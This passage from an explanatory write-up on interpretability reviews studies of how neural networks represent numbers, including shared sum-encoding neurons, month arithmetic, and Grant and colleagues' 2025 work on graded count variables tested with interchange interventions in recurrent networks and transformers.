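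They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that the tasks share. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. Each neuron's response repeats at an interval, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and together the 28 neurons encode the sum. A neuron that detects odd sums looks like a heuristic on its own, so the two studies may partly describe the same computation at different levels.

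The model correctly answered all the month questions with a sum of 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the answer wraps around to a new year. On many of the questions it got wrong, it had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. When the researchers took states from month questions the model had answered incorrectly and swapped them into additions, the correct sum came out 63% of the time. The drop in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the model has two computational states. The study doesn't explain how the conversion works, and it covers only one model.

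### Variables that work better for some values

A network can also use one variable throughout, but less precisely for some values than for others. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. They left out 4, 9, 14 and 17 during training to check that the networks could handle new numbers, and analyzed only networks with over 99% accuracy.

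One algorithm for this task counts up while reading, counts down while responding and stops at zero. If the network implements this algorithm, replacing a count of 7 with 3 during the response should make it produce three more tokens and stop. Grant and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which carry a single state from each step to the next. When the tokens to be counted differed from the response tokens, this algorithm matched the networks better than one that keeps two separate counts.

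The reliability of swaps fell fairly smoothly as the counts got larger and as the difference between the old and new counts increased. Grant and colleagues therefore describe the count as a "graded" variable. They point out that both the networks' training and the search for the alignment involved small numbers more often than large ones.

A clique search on such a network could easily select the small counts and leave out the large ones. The two groups would then look like different states, even though the network used the same counter for both. We can plot the success rate against the size of the count to distinguish a change of algorithm, which should produce a fairly sudden drop, from a graded variable, which produces a gradual decline.

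The IIA also depends on the choice of map. In one type of recurrent network, rotations gave a low IIA when the counted tokens and the response tokens were identical. A more general linear map raised it above 95%, but it did so for both the algorithm with a single count and the one with two separate counts, so the high score couldn't show which algorithm the network used.

Two-layer transformers solved the task differently. Grant and colleagues replaced the state at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. This left the network's behavior unchanged in 96.4% of cases, so it wasn't relying on a running count stored there. An algorithm that recomputes the count at every step, adding 1 for each token read and subtracting 1 for each response, had an IIA of 80.0%.

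The researchers suspected that these transformers also used the tokens' positions, which determine the count when every token is counted. They trained other transformers on sequences with meaningless tokens mixed in, so that position no longer determined the count. The same algorithm's IIA rose to 93.5%, which suggests that the use of position had caused much of the original shortfall.
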